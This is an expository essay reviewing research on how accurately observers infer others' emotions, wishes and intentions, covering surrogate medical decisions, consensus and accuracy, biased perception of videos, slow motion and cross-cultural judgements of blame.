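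Readers who resembled the author did slightly better. The median kappa across emotions was 0.28 for them and 0.24 for the others. The majority vote of the similar readers found 29% of the emotions that authors had chosen, against 24% for the less similar readers (both averaged over the emotions). Sharing a background seems to close only a small part of the gap between author and reader.

Li and colleagues also tested five language models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. The models' majority vote identified 50% of the authors' emotions, and the emotions it named were correct about as often as those named by the human vote. Its kappas still fell in the same range of 0 to 0.45.

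All five models gave the same answer on 84% of the decisions about whether a post expressed a given emotion, while the human readers were unanimous on 70%. Both figures are high partly because most posts do not express most emotions. Although the models agreed with each other more often, they did not come close to matching the authors' labels. A machine trained on either group's answers would learn how a post comes across, which may be quite different from what its author meant.

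### Guessing thoughts in a conversation

A post leaves out the writer's face, voice and circumstances, so readers might do better in person. The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to test how well people infer each other's thoughts and feelings, an ability he called empathic accuracy. In the original procedure, a hidden camera films two people chatting while they wait for an experiment to begin. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches it again, and the experimenter stops it at the moments the other person marked. The viewer guesses in writing what the other person was thinking or feeling, and independent raters score how closely the guess matches the other person's report.

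Strangers typically earn roughly a fifth of the possible points, and close friends and couples about a third. A guess can earn partial credit, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. They also depend on the raters' judgement of whether two sentences express the same thought. Still, this procedure comes closer than most to what Armstrong's proposal needs, because it compares an outsider's reading of behaviour with the target's own account of what was going on in their mind. Friends' advantage suggests that people use what they know about the particular target as well as whatever ability everyone shares.

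### Relatives who must decide for a patient

When patients can no longer make decisions, doctors in many countries ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. To test how well surrogates predict these choices, researchers describe a possible illness to patients who can still decide and ask whether they would want a given treatment. The surrogate independently predicts the patient's answer.

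*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, reviewed 16 studies covering 151 imagined scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of scenarios about dementia and similar conditions, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with individual results from 33% to 100%.

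The 68% figure is hard to judge without knowing how similar patients' wishes are. Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of what Americans in general want. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

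The rule uses no information about the individual patient, so the surrogates' personal knowledge did not measurably improve overall accuracy. These scenarios were probably easier than most, since surrogates did ten points better on them than in the review as a whole. The surrogates may also have been right about some unusual patients whom the rule got wrong, and wrong about some ordinary ones, which equal totals would not show.

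A later study of stroke, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how little insight a high percentage may require. In one scenario, patients could have a drug that dissolves blood clots or no treatment at all:

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

Surrogates were right in 192 of 200 cases, or 96%. But five patients refused the drug, and surrogates identified only one of them. Random guesses with the same proportion of refusals would have been right about 95% of the time, so kappa is only 0.18. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. Across all four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, which seems better than the 68% in the earlier review.

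The most detailed recent evidence comes from *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), which analysed answers from 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over whose partners had taken part in the same survey. Respondents rated how important 11 things would be to their partner in the last months of life, such as being free of pain or choosing where to die, on a four-point scale. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of the 11 items and correctly classed 8.6 as important or unimportant to their partner. They were wrong most often about choosing where to die, which 42% misclassified.

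Over 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The more confident respondents were only slightly more accurate. Those who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well matched 0.66 more of the 11 answers than those who said they knew little.

The survey also asked about three medical decisions. One was whether to forgo all life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack if doctors thought the patient was unlikely to regain the capacity to decide. Respondents predicted their partner's answer correctly 81% of the time, the best result in the study. But 94.6% of the sample said they would forgo such measures, so a stranger who guessed that everybody would forgo them would have been right about 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower partly because some respondents said they had no idea, but 8.4% gave a wrong answer, compared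 with about 5% for the stranger.

### Why relatives get it wrong

People who predict someone else's wishes often start from their own. This works well when most people want the same thing, and it makes the surrogate look perceptive. It fails for patients with unusual wishes, who most need a surrogate who knows them. Armstrong's proposal has the same weakness if observers using the shared faculty mainly imagine what they would want in the target's place.

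*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own. The researchers also suggest that some errors arise from differences in attitudes to risk. A husband may know that his wife dreads being helpless and also wants to live, but misjudge how she weighs the two. He could then choose wrongly for her if he would accept a one in ten chance of recovery and she would not.

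Patients' answers also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. If the same share changed their answer to a single yes-or-no question, a surrogate who knew exactly what every patient wanted today would later be wrong about 30% of them. Such changes limit how well any prediction can match what a patient would say when the decision arises. They don't explain most of the errors in the studies above, where the surrogate and the patient usually answer at about the same time.

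Computer predictions have the same problem, and so far they have been only modestly more accurate than relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Georg Starke and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1,811 people from the Swiss survey to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, more often than the partners were. Guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time if the proportion who wanted resuscitation was similar to that in Meier and colleagues' sample. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng) reports about 70% accuracy for GPT-4, a language model from 2023, after it had seen a sample of each patient's other choices.

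*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found a similar pattern for preferences between AI answers. Language models predicted which judgement a particular person had made, where random choice would be right a third of the time. Without any information about the person, they were right on average 45% of the time on questions of harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. Examples of that person's earlier judgements raised these averages to 48% and 51%. With someone else's examples, the models did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than with the right person's. Information about the individual helped, but the models could make most of their correct predictions without it.

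### Whether higher consensus goes with higher accuracy

If observers were usually more accurate when they agreed more, engineers could use consensus as a rough sign of accuracy when they can't ask the target. Accurate observers have to agree to some extent, and a large group has to agree more than the pair considered earlier to be equally accurate. If many observers' ratings correlate with each other at r on average, their average correlation with the truth cannot exceed √r, because otherwise the mean rating of a large enough group would correlate with the truth at more than 1. An r of 0.13 allows an average accuracy of at most 0.36, and an r of 0.45 allows at most 0.67. Low consensus therefore rules out high accuracy, though observers who agree closely may still be inaccurate.

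Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human (2022), in *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments*, tested whether observers make use of that room. They combined 58 studies in which 4,162 people made 497,780 judgements about 3,847 targets, from photographs of faces or from brief meetings. The studies covered 24 attributes, from extraversion to political party, and each had a criterion such as the target's own report. Consensus, again the target's share of the variation, averaged only 0.13. It varied greatly between attributes and between sets of targets:

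| Judgement | What observers saw | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | A brief meeting | 0.46 |
| Intelligence | A brief meeting | 0.11 |
| Neuroticism | A brief meeting | 0.08 |
| Political affiliation | A brief meeting | 0.04 |
| Rich or poor | Photographs of faces | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Male or female | High-contrast images of faces | 0.11 and 0.46 |
| Male or female | Computer-generated faces | 0.71 |

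The figures for sex show that consensus also depends on the pictures. People agree almost perfectly about the sex of ordinary faces, but the experimenters had altered these images to make the judgement harder.

Accuracy was higher in studies with higher consensus. For ratings on a scale, Bjornsdottir and colleagues measured accuracy by how much the rating rose for each one-unit increase in the target's true score. This slope was 0.069 when consensus was one standard deviation above average and 0.008 when it was one standard deviation below. These slopes are not correlations, and they do not measure how often an observer would be right.

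For judgements with two possible answers, the slopes were 1.08 log-odds at high consensus and −0.24 at low consensus. Assuming that the two answers are equally common, that observers use them equally often, and that the analysis coded them one unit apart, observers were right about 63% of the time at high consensus and 47% at low consensus. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

This result is less firm than the size of the data set suggests. Consensus is a property of a whole study, so the analysis compares 58 studies, many of which share targets or observers, rather than half a million independent judgements. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the studies tested attributes for which there was some reason to expect accuracy. The data may therefore include few cases where people share a false belief, which is where consensus is most misleading. For instance, people agree to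 some extent about which faces look trustworthy, but Bjornsdottir and colleagues cite evidence that these judgements are not accurate. They suggest that higher consensus might even go with greater error when an attribute leaves no visible trace.

The link is therefore useful mainly for detecting inaccurate judgements. If observers hardly agree about what someone wants, an engineer can be confident that most of them are misjudging the target. If they agree strongly, the target's behaviour may have given them good evidence, or it may only have reminded them of the same stereotype. None of the 24 attributes was a momentary goal or a reason for acting, so nobody knows whether the link is equally strong for those.

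### When the target is a poor witness

All of these comparisons mislead us if the target's own answer is wrong. People may not remember what they felt, may prefer a flattering answer or may never have thought about the question. Observers are sometimes the better judges. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples with ratings of 44,178 people and found that observers' ratings of personality predicted academic achievement and job performance considerably better than self-ratings did. Job performance is often rated by a supervisor, so part of this advantage may be one observer agreeing with another, but this is less of a concern with grades.

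Observers do not know best about everything. Job performance depends on what people do in front of others, which observers can see. Connelly and Ones found that seeing someone frequently was not enough to help observers much, while a close personal relationship helped a lot, especially for traits that show little on the outside, such as emotional stability. Wants and regrets are at least as well hidden, so the person described probably keeps more of an advantage over observers in judging them.

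Some of the disagreement between authors and readers may also come from the authors. Two of Li's colleagues checked the authors' labels and flagged 9.2% as ones the post could not reasonably support. The researchers kept these labels, because an odd label may be a careless click or a true report of a feeling the words did not show. Authors were also labelling posts up to a year old. The instructions asked what emotions the post expressed, so an author who wrote a cheerful post on a miserable day could reasonably have answered "joy". Readers who agreed would have matched the label without learning how the author felt.

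Outsiders can also be too quick to find fault with a target's answers. Meier and colleagues describe some of the preferences in their survey as inconsistent because people rejected life-prolonging treatment but wanted resuscitation. However, the resuscitation question concerned the respondent's current state of health, while the question about life-prolonging treatment concerned someone who was unlikely to recover the capacity to decide. A person can consistently want resuscitation in the first situation and refuse treatment in the second.

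A surrogate's prediction usually can't be checked against the best criterion, the patient's own answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a patient who has lost the capacity to decide cannot confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have changed in the meantime. They recommend testing predictions on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability, and then repeating the questions with those who lose it and recover. Where the two answers differ, researchers would have to decide which one the surrogate should have predicted.

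## Watching the same footage and seeing different intentions

Observers who watch the same film still disagree about the intentions they see in it, partly in predictable ways. They can't be disagreeing because they saw the person in different company, which may be why a woman's relatives and coworkers disagree about her.

In a classic study published in 1954, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril asked students from two Ivy League colleges to judge disputed penalties in a football game between their teams. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) reports that students were much more likely to find fault with penalties against their own team than with those against the other side. Hastorf and Cantril concluded that loyalty had unconsciously shaped what the students saw.

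### One protest, two causes

Kahan and colleagues modelled their own experiment on the football study. Participants played jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the law in the case prohibited intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who wanted to enter or leave a building. The police said the protesters had done this, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately for their cause. Everyone watched essentially the same video, but half believed it showed an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic, and the other half believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the ban on openly gay soldiers.

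The film had to be believable as either protest. Kahan explains in a Cultural Cognition Project blog post, *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, that the team found no stock footage that would work. They instead used scenes from a day in 2009 when the Westboro church, known for its anti-gay pickets, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a large crowd of counterdemonstrators. The people on film had come for neither of the reasons viewers were given, so the experiment can't show which viewers read their intentions correctly.

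The researchers grouped viewers by two questions about how society should work. Hierarchical people think that rights and positions should depend on such things as sex, class and family, and egalitarians reject this. Individualists think that people should look after themselves, and communitarians think that society should make sure everyone's needs are met. The table gives the share of each group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians:

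| Viewers' outlook | Told it was an abortion protest | Told it was a military protest |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |

Answers about whether the protesters had screamed in people's faces followed a similar pattern. Kahan and colleagues describe one reading of the film as dissent "intended only to persuade" and the other as intimidation "calculated to interfere" with other people's freedom. Viewers who disagreed about the facts were therefore also likely to disagree about what the protesters meant to do.

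The cause changed which viewers saw blocking but had little effect on how many did. If the four groups were the same size, 58% of viewers saw blocking in the abortion version and 59% in the military version, so a researcher who looked only at these totals would conclude that the cause made no difference.

A hierarchical communitarian and an egalitarian individualist who watched the same version would agree about blocking 44% of the time for the abortion protest and 48% for the military one, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Two people with the same outlook would not agree much more often than any two viewers. On average, they would agree 55% of the time rather than 51% in the abortion version, and 60% rather than 52% in the military version. The researchers write that egalitarian individualists "overwhelmingly dismissed" the claim of blocking in the military version, but 45%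 of them accepted it. Viewers' values clearly affected their answers, but guessing each viewer's answer from the majority view in their group would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

Kahan and colleagues attribute the effect of outlook to an unconscious tendency to see facts that suit one's own group. But viewers without this tendency could also disagree if they began with different beliefs about protesters. Suppose one viewer thinks that 70% of people who picket abortion clinics want to keep patients out, and another thinks that 30% do. The film then shows something that is twice as likely if the protesters want to keep patients out as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the first viewer should now be 82% sure that they do, and the second 46% sure. The viewers gave the film the same weight as evidence, but they would return opposite verdicts. Group loyalty may also have influenced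 their starting beliefs.

Viewers may also have disagreed about what counts as blocking. If a pedestrian has to step around a protester, someone who dislikes the protest may call that blocking, while someone who supports it may not. In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025) found that a protest's cause can affect people's judgements even when nobody disputes what the protesters did. In three experiments with 2,776 people, they described protest actions, such as blocking a road, and asked whether each was acceptable. Progressives accepted more of the actions when they shared the protesters' aims. Conservatives were somewhat more tolerant of protests for restricting abortion than of protests against restricting it, but they objected equally to protests for and against cutting police funding.

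Reimer and colleagues asked what was acceptable, not what had happened, so their work is not a replication of the protest study, and there seems to be no direct replication. Their results suggest that some viewers who reported blocking may have been expressing disapproval. They also make it doubtful that every group applies a double standard to the same extent. In the film study, all four groups shifted, by 21 to 35 percentage points.

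### The police chase

An earlier experiment used video from a real lawsuit. One night in 2001, Victor Harris fled from police near Atlanta who had caught him driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. After about nine miles, Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car, and the crash left Harris paralysed. Harris sued, and the case, *Scott v. Harris*, reached the Supreme Court in 2007. Eight of the nine justices sided with Scott, relying heavily on video from the police cars. Justice Scalia wrote for them that no reasonable jury could have believed Harris's version of events, and the Court put the video online. Justice Stevens thought the same video supported the lower courts, which had sided with Harris.

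In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) showed the video to about 1,350 Americans, along with a list of facts that both sides accepted. About 75% agreed that the danger from Harris's driving justified risking his life to end the chase, so two random viewers would agree about this roughly 62% of the time. They would agree only half the time about whether the chase had been worth the danger to the public, since 45% said it had not.

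Black viewers disagreed most with the Court. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant strong agreement that the force was justified, they averaged 3.51 and white viewers averaged 4.55. There were only about 80 black viewers, so their average is less certain. Liberals scored 0.79 points below conservatives, Democrats 0.75 below Republicans, and egalitarians 0.59 below people with a hierarchical outlook. University graduates, people from the Northeast and viewers with lower incomes were also less convinced than others that the force was justified. Older viewers did not see less danger in Harris's driving, although Stevens had suggested they would because they had learned to overtake on dark two-lane roads.

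To show how such differences combine, the researchers used a statistical model to predict the answers of imaginary jurors. Ron, a rich and very conservative white man from the far West, would have an 88% chance of saying that Harris was much more to blame than the police. Linda, a liberal black woman from the Northeast with a modest salary, would have a 16% chance. Based on the model's figures, Ron and Linda would choose the same answer about blame, out of five options, 17% of the time, compared with 46% for two members of the general public.

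But few people resemble Ron or Linda so closely. Race, politics, income, outlook and the other characteristics together explained only 4% to 14% of the variation in answers, depending on the question. As with the protest, observers with identical backgrounds would still have disagreed a good deal.

All the viewers knew that Harris had ended up paralysed, so hindsight may have affected their answers, as it may have affected the doctors in Ottawa. Kahan and colleagues set hindsight aside because it affects everyone, so it can't explain why groups disagree. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an engineer who planned to use the majority's answer as a standard would be wrong to ignore hindsight, because it can change that answer.

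### Slow motion and perceived intent

In four experiments with 1,610 people, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) found that slow motion could make the same action look more intentional than it did at normal speed. The experiments, reported in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, used surveillance footage of a murder and television replays of violent contact in professional American football.

The likely reason is that slow motion makes people feel that the person on screen had longer to think. Participants rated how much time the gunman had to assess the situation before firing, on a scale from 0 (almost none) to 100 (quite a lot). The average was 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*.

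The researchers also used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries at each speed. At normal speed, 39 juries unanimously found that the gunman had meant to kill, compared with 150 in slow motion. A much smaller change in individual opinion can produce this nearly fourfold increase. If twelve jurors decide independently, we would expect 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 when about 76% of viewers see an intent to kill, because 0.76 to the twelfth power is about 0.04. We would expect 150 when about 85% of viewers see it. Real jurors discuss the case, so the effect on actual verdicts could be larger or smaller.

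Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that slow-motion viewers still felt the gunman had had more time, and still saw more intent, even when they knew how much time had really passed. Prosecutors in a murder case against a man named Lewis had argued that slow motion could not have biased the jurors, because they had seen the video at both speeds. In WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*, Caruso replies that seeing both speeds reduced the effect in experiments but did not eliminate it.

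At the percentages implied by the simulated juries, two viewers would agree about whether the gunman meant to kill 64% of the time at normal speed and 75% of the time in slow motion. In other cases, agreement could stay the same while the majority reversed. If 30% of viewers called a tackle deliberate at normal speed and 70% did so in slow motion, two viewers would agree 58% of the time at either speed. Correlations between viewers' ratings would also stay the same if slow motion raised every rating by one point.

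Later studies of football referees have produced mixed results. In support of Caruso and colleagues, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees chose more severe cards when they watched fouls in slow motion, with a clear effect for hard tackles. But a referee who chooses a red card may have seen the contact more clearly without thinking it was more deliberate.

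*Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* measured perceived intent directly and found no significant difference between normal speed and slow motion. In slow motion, at a quarter of normal speed, officials distinguished more clearly between fouls, judging yellow-card fouls less severe and red-card fouls more severe. Both studies therefore found that serious fouls look worse in slow motion, but the second gives no reason to think that every act looks more intentional. Its participants were elite officials with long practice at judging tackles, so the result may not apply to jurors or ordinary viewers.

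The sharper distinction between fouls would also tend to raise the correlation between two officials' ratings, because raters agree more when the cases look more different. A coefficient of agreement would rise both for the officials, because they could see better, and for the viewers of the murder video, because slow motion had given them all the same false impression of time.

### Finding the influence

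Allegiance lowers agreement only when observers have different allegiances. If the researchers had shown the military protest only to hierarchical individualists, 83% would have seen blocking, and two of them picked at random would have agreed 72% of the time. In a panel of egalitarian communitarians, only 35% would have seen blocking. Within either panel, the shared outlook would push most people towards the same answer, much as slow motion did.

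An engineer can detect an effect of outlook by recruiting observers with different outlooks and comparing their answers. But if they all watch the slowed version, this comparison won't reveal the effect of slow motion, however varied the observers are. The engineer would have to show the same act at different speeds to different people, as Caruso and colleagues did. A similar experiment could test whether the wording of the question or the point at which the video starts changes people's answers. Deciding which version gives the right answer would still require other evidence of what the person on screen intended.

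## Mental states and blame across cultures

The viewers who disagreed about the police chase were all Americans. Despite their political differences, they may have shared assumptions about intention and blame that comparing Americans with one another would not reveal. Psychologists and anthropologists have looked for such assumptions by asking the same questions in societies that have much less in common.

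Suppose a man leaves a market with someone else's bag. Observers may disagree about whether he knew the bag was not his, or they may agree that he took it by mistake but disagree about whether that excuses him. An engineer who wants to infer what people want needs observers to agree about what the man was thinking, but does not need them to agree about whether a mistake excuses him. But most of the cross-cultural evidence is about blame, which is easy to misread. If people in one society would punish the man severely, they may think he was stealing or that a mistake is no excuse.

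### Explaining behaviour and describing faces

In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller published a comparison of how people in the United States and India explained good and bad things that others had done. American adults more often pointed to the person's character, and Indian adults to the circumstances, such as the person's obligations to others. The youngest children in the two countries gave similar explanations, so people probably learn the difference as they grow up. But people who explain an action differently may still agree about what the person was thinking. If a man fails to repay a loan, an American who calls him selfish and an Indian who mentions his daughter's wedding may both believe that he could have paid and chose not to.

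In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring what people attribute to others. They asked 43 Hadza adults and 45 American adults to describe six photographs of faces in their own words. The Hadza live in northern Tanzania and, at the time of the study, still got most of their food by hunting and gathering. The photographs showed posed expressions that many psychologists think everyone recognises as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

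The Americans named an inner state, such as a feeling or an intention, in 97% of their answers, and the Hadza did so in 70%. The Hadza named an action, such as crying or looking, in 49% of theirs, compared with 6% for the Americans. One answer could count as both, so at least 19% of the Hadza answers must have named both.

The difference was clearest for a pouting face, which 76% of the Americans called sad. Among the Hadza, 42% said the person was crying, 26% said angry and 12% said sad. Someone who says "crying" may well assume the person is sad, so counting emotion words probably understates how often the Hadza inferred a feeling. Their language may also have limited their answers. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, whereas English has hundreds for emotions alone.

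Overall, the Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. The expected answers came from the theory the researchers were testing, so these figures do not measure how far the Hadza agreed with each other. The Hadza agreed about the scowl almost as much as the Americans did. It looked angry to 67% of the Hadza and 69% of the Americans, so two Hadza picked at random would both have called it angry 45% of the time, and two Americans 48%. But for a wrinkled nose, 69% of the Americans named disgust and none of the Hadza did.

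In a second experiment, participants heard a short story that named an emotion and then chose which of two faces fitted it. When one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant, 43 of 48 Hadza participants did better than chance. When the faces were equally pleasant and equally excited, and so differed only in the particular emotion, 28 of 48 did. The Hadza and the Americans therefore largely agreed about whether someone felt good or bad, but agreed less about which emotion the person felt.

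Participants also agree more easily when they choose between two faces, just as they do when they choose from a printed list of goals in experiments on movement. Gendron and colleagues point out that this method has made even invented emotions appear universal. Researchers, including Gendron, had published eleven earlier experiments on emotion in small-scale societies since 2008. Four of these supported universal recognition, and in three of those four, participants chose from a set of options.

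### Keeping quiet about other minds

In parts of the Pacific, people say that nobody can know what another person is thinking, or that it is wrong to guess aloud. Anthropologists call this opacity of mind. *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, by Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, reports that people in some of these societies may get into trouble for gossiping about others' intentions. It also describes the anthropologist Bambi Schieffelin's work among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea. When a Bosavi child mentions what someone feels, adults correct the child by naming what everyone can see, such as crying instead of sadness. These corrections suggest that the children begin to infer feelings without any encouragement.

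Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, summarise the anthropologist Alan Rumsey's study of transcripts of conversations and legal disputes among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea. Ku Waru parents and young children mentioned particular beliefs and desires much less often than similar pairs in North America. In disputes, speakers almost never said what another person had been thinking, and argued that only God could know why someone had broken a rule. Yet Ku Waru parents and children talked about lying and deceit much more often than the North Americans.

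Barrett and Saxe distinguish three reasons why people might make little use of mental states. They may be unable to, because nobody has taught them to think that way. They may consider it rude, or they may see little point in it, for instance because strict social roles already determine what everyone will do.

The Ku Waru can clearly think about other minds, because warning a child about liars requires understanding that one person may want another to believe something false. Rumsey himself offers a fourth explanation. He thinks the Ku Waru say minds are unknowable in order to remind each other not to trust what people say about their own intentions. A society with this norm may therefore pay more attention to hidden motives than one without it.

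The evidence from Yasawa, an island in Fiji, is harder to interpret. Yasawans regard a person's thoughts as private and not to be discussed. McNamara, Willard and colleagues compared them with Fijians of Indian descent, who have no such norm, and with North Americans in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*. Participants heard stories that stated what a character knew or wanted, then rated whether the character had acted on purpose (−2) or by accident (+2). Yasawans gave accidents an average rating of −0.09, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The other two groups rated the same accidents more than one point closer to "by accident".

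This is one of the few results showing people in different societies attributing different mental states to the same person. The Yasawans may have doubted that the accidents were really accidents. McNamara and colleagues mention local beliefs about sorcery, which link illness and death to the hidden intentions of people nearby. But someone who thinks it improper to judge a stranger's thoughts might also choose the middle of the scale to avoid answering. The Yasawans still rated deliberate harms about a point closer to "on purpose" than accidents, so they were not indifferent to the question.

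Researchers have also tested mind-reading directly with false-belief tasks. In a typical version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, someone moves the ball to a box, and the participant says where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the ball has moved. McNamara and colleagues report that children in traditional communities often pass such tests later than other children, especially where people avoid talking about minds. In an adult version that Curtin and colleagues describe, indigenous Fijians were less likely than Indo-Fijians and North Americans to use a person's false belief to predict what that person would do.

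These tasks may not measure the same thing everywhere. A participant who never speculates about other people's thoughts may say where the ball is, because only that part of the question has a proper answer. Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, argues in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that researchers can compare infants across societies fairly safely, because infants have absorbed little of their culture. He thinks experiments with infants and young children in several traditional societies have shown that early mind-reading is universal. Adults are much harder to compare, since their answers also depend on what they think the question means and what answer would be polite.

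The evidence therefore counts strongly against a general inability to think about other minds. It does not show whether people say little out of politeness or lack of interest. Researchers could learn more by watching what people do. If a villager refuses to discuss whether a visitor means to steal but locks up her valuables when he arrives, she has attributed that intention to him without saying so.

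### The same stories in ten societies

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest experiment on blame. The researchers interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities that lived by foraging, herding or growing food, including the Hadza, the Yasawans and the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

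Each participant heard four stories: a theft, a blow to someone's face, the poisoning of a village well and the breaking of a food taboo. The stories varied in what they implied about the person's intentions. In one version of the theft, a man deliberately took another man's bag, and in another he mistook it for his own. Other versions did not mention intention but said that the man had seen expensive things in the bag, which gave him a motive, or that he had seen it held nothing of value, which took the motive away. Participants rated how bad the act was, how far the person deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

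Across all the societies, the odds of a harsher rating were about five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. Someone with an even chance of calling the accidental version at least "bad" would have about a five in six chance of saying the same of the deliberate version. The effect varied greatly between acts. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for breaking a food taboo, and that last effect could be due to chance.

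Intent made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Curtin and colleagues later reanalysed the data and put the gap between judgments of deliberate and accidental acts at 1.35 standard deviations in Los Angeles, 1.80 in Storozhnitsa and only 0.08 in Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect of intent in Yasawa or among the Himba. The Hadza also gave intent little or no weight when judging the theft and the poisoning, although people across the ten societies considered these the most harmful acts.

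The samples were small. According to McNamara and colleagues, 66 of the participants came from Yasawa, which leaves an average of about 28 for each of the other societies. Half of them heard the deliberate or motivated version of any given story, so the average for one version of one story in one society is typically based on about 14 people. Individuals also varied a good deal within societies, with a variance in general severity of 0.81 in the researchers' statistical model, compared with 1.05 between societies.

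Another set of stories tested excuses. In each, one man hit another, but his reason varied:

| Why the man hit someone | How far people excused him |
|---|---|
| The other man was attacking him | Largely, in virtually every society |
| The other man was in the way of a bucket he needed to put out a fire | Largely, in virtually every society |
| He had a history of mental illness | Largely in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, not at all in Yasawa |
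| He wrongly thought that he was stepping into a real fight | Largely in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, not at all in Yasawa |
| He believed that hitting weak people toughens them and is a good thing to do | Nowhere |

The two excuses that people accepted nearly everywhere involved things a bystander could see, an attacker or a fire, rather than a mistaken belief. Curtin and colleagues argue that accepting any of these excuses involves thinking about the man's state of mind. That is doubtful for self-defence, because someone could excuse the man simply because the other man attacked him. People in some societies may follow a simpler rule that fits the results, accepting an excuse only if others could have witnessed what happened.

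### Did everyone understand the questions?

In Yasawa, people gave much the same mild rating to every act, deliberate or not. Sperber suggests that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. He also doubts that phrases such as "on purpose" and "bad person" mean nearly the same thing in all ten societies. He thinks the theft story was a poor test for Yasawa because it took place among strangers, whereas almost all Yasawans know each other, and they find it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from a fellow villager.

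H. Clark Barrett, who led the study, replied that some, much or even all of the variation might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories. He defended collecting comparable data from many places before explaining the results. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, objected that this reply undermined the paper's main conclusion, because the data show only that people answered the questions differently. The objection is fair for any single society, but it is weaker against the finding that people excused self-defence almost everywhere, since misunderstandings would be unlikely to produce the same answer in so many places.

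McNamara and colleagues tested the Yasawan result again with 151 Yasawans, 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 Americans and Canadians. They added failed attempts, in which someone means harm but causes none, as when a man tries to poison a well with a powder that turns out to be harmless. Participants rated each act from −2 for extremely bad to +2 for extremely good. The table shows how each group rated other acts compared with an accident that did harm:

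| Compared with a harmful accident | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt to do harm | 0.20 better | 0.85 worse | 0.50 worse |
| Deliberate harm | 0.29 worse | 1.36 worse | 0.66 worse |
| No bad intention and no harm | 0.81 better | 1.13 better | 0.78 better |

The bottom row answers part of Sperber's objection. The Yasawans distinguished a harmful accident from a harmless act about as sharply as the North Americans did, so this time they were not just pointing to the middle of the scale. They also judged deliberate harm worse than accidental harm, so they gave intent some weight. They were the only group to judge a harmful accident worse than a failed attempt.

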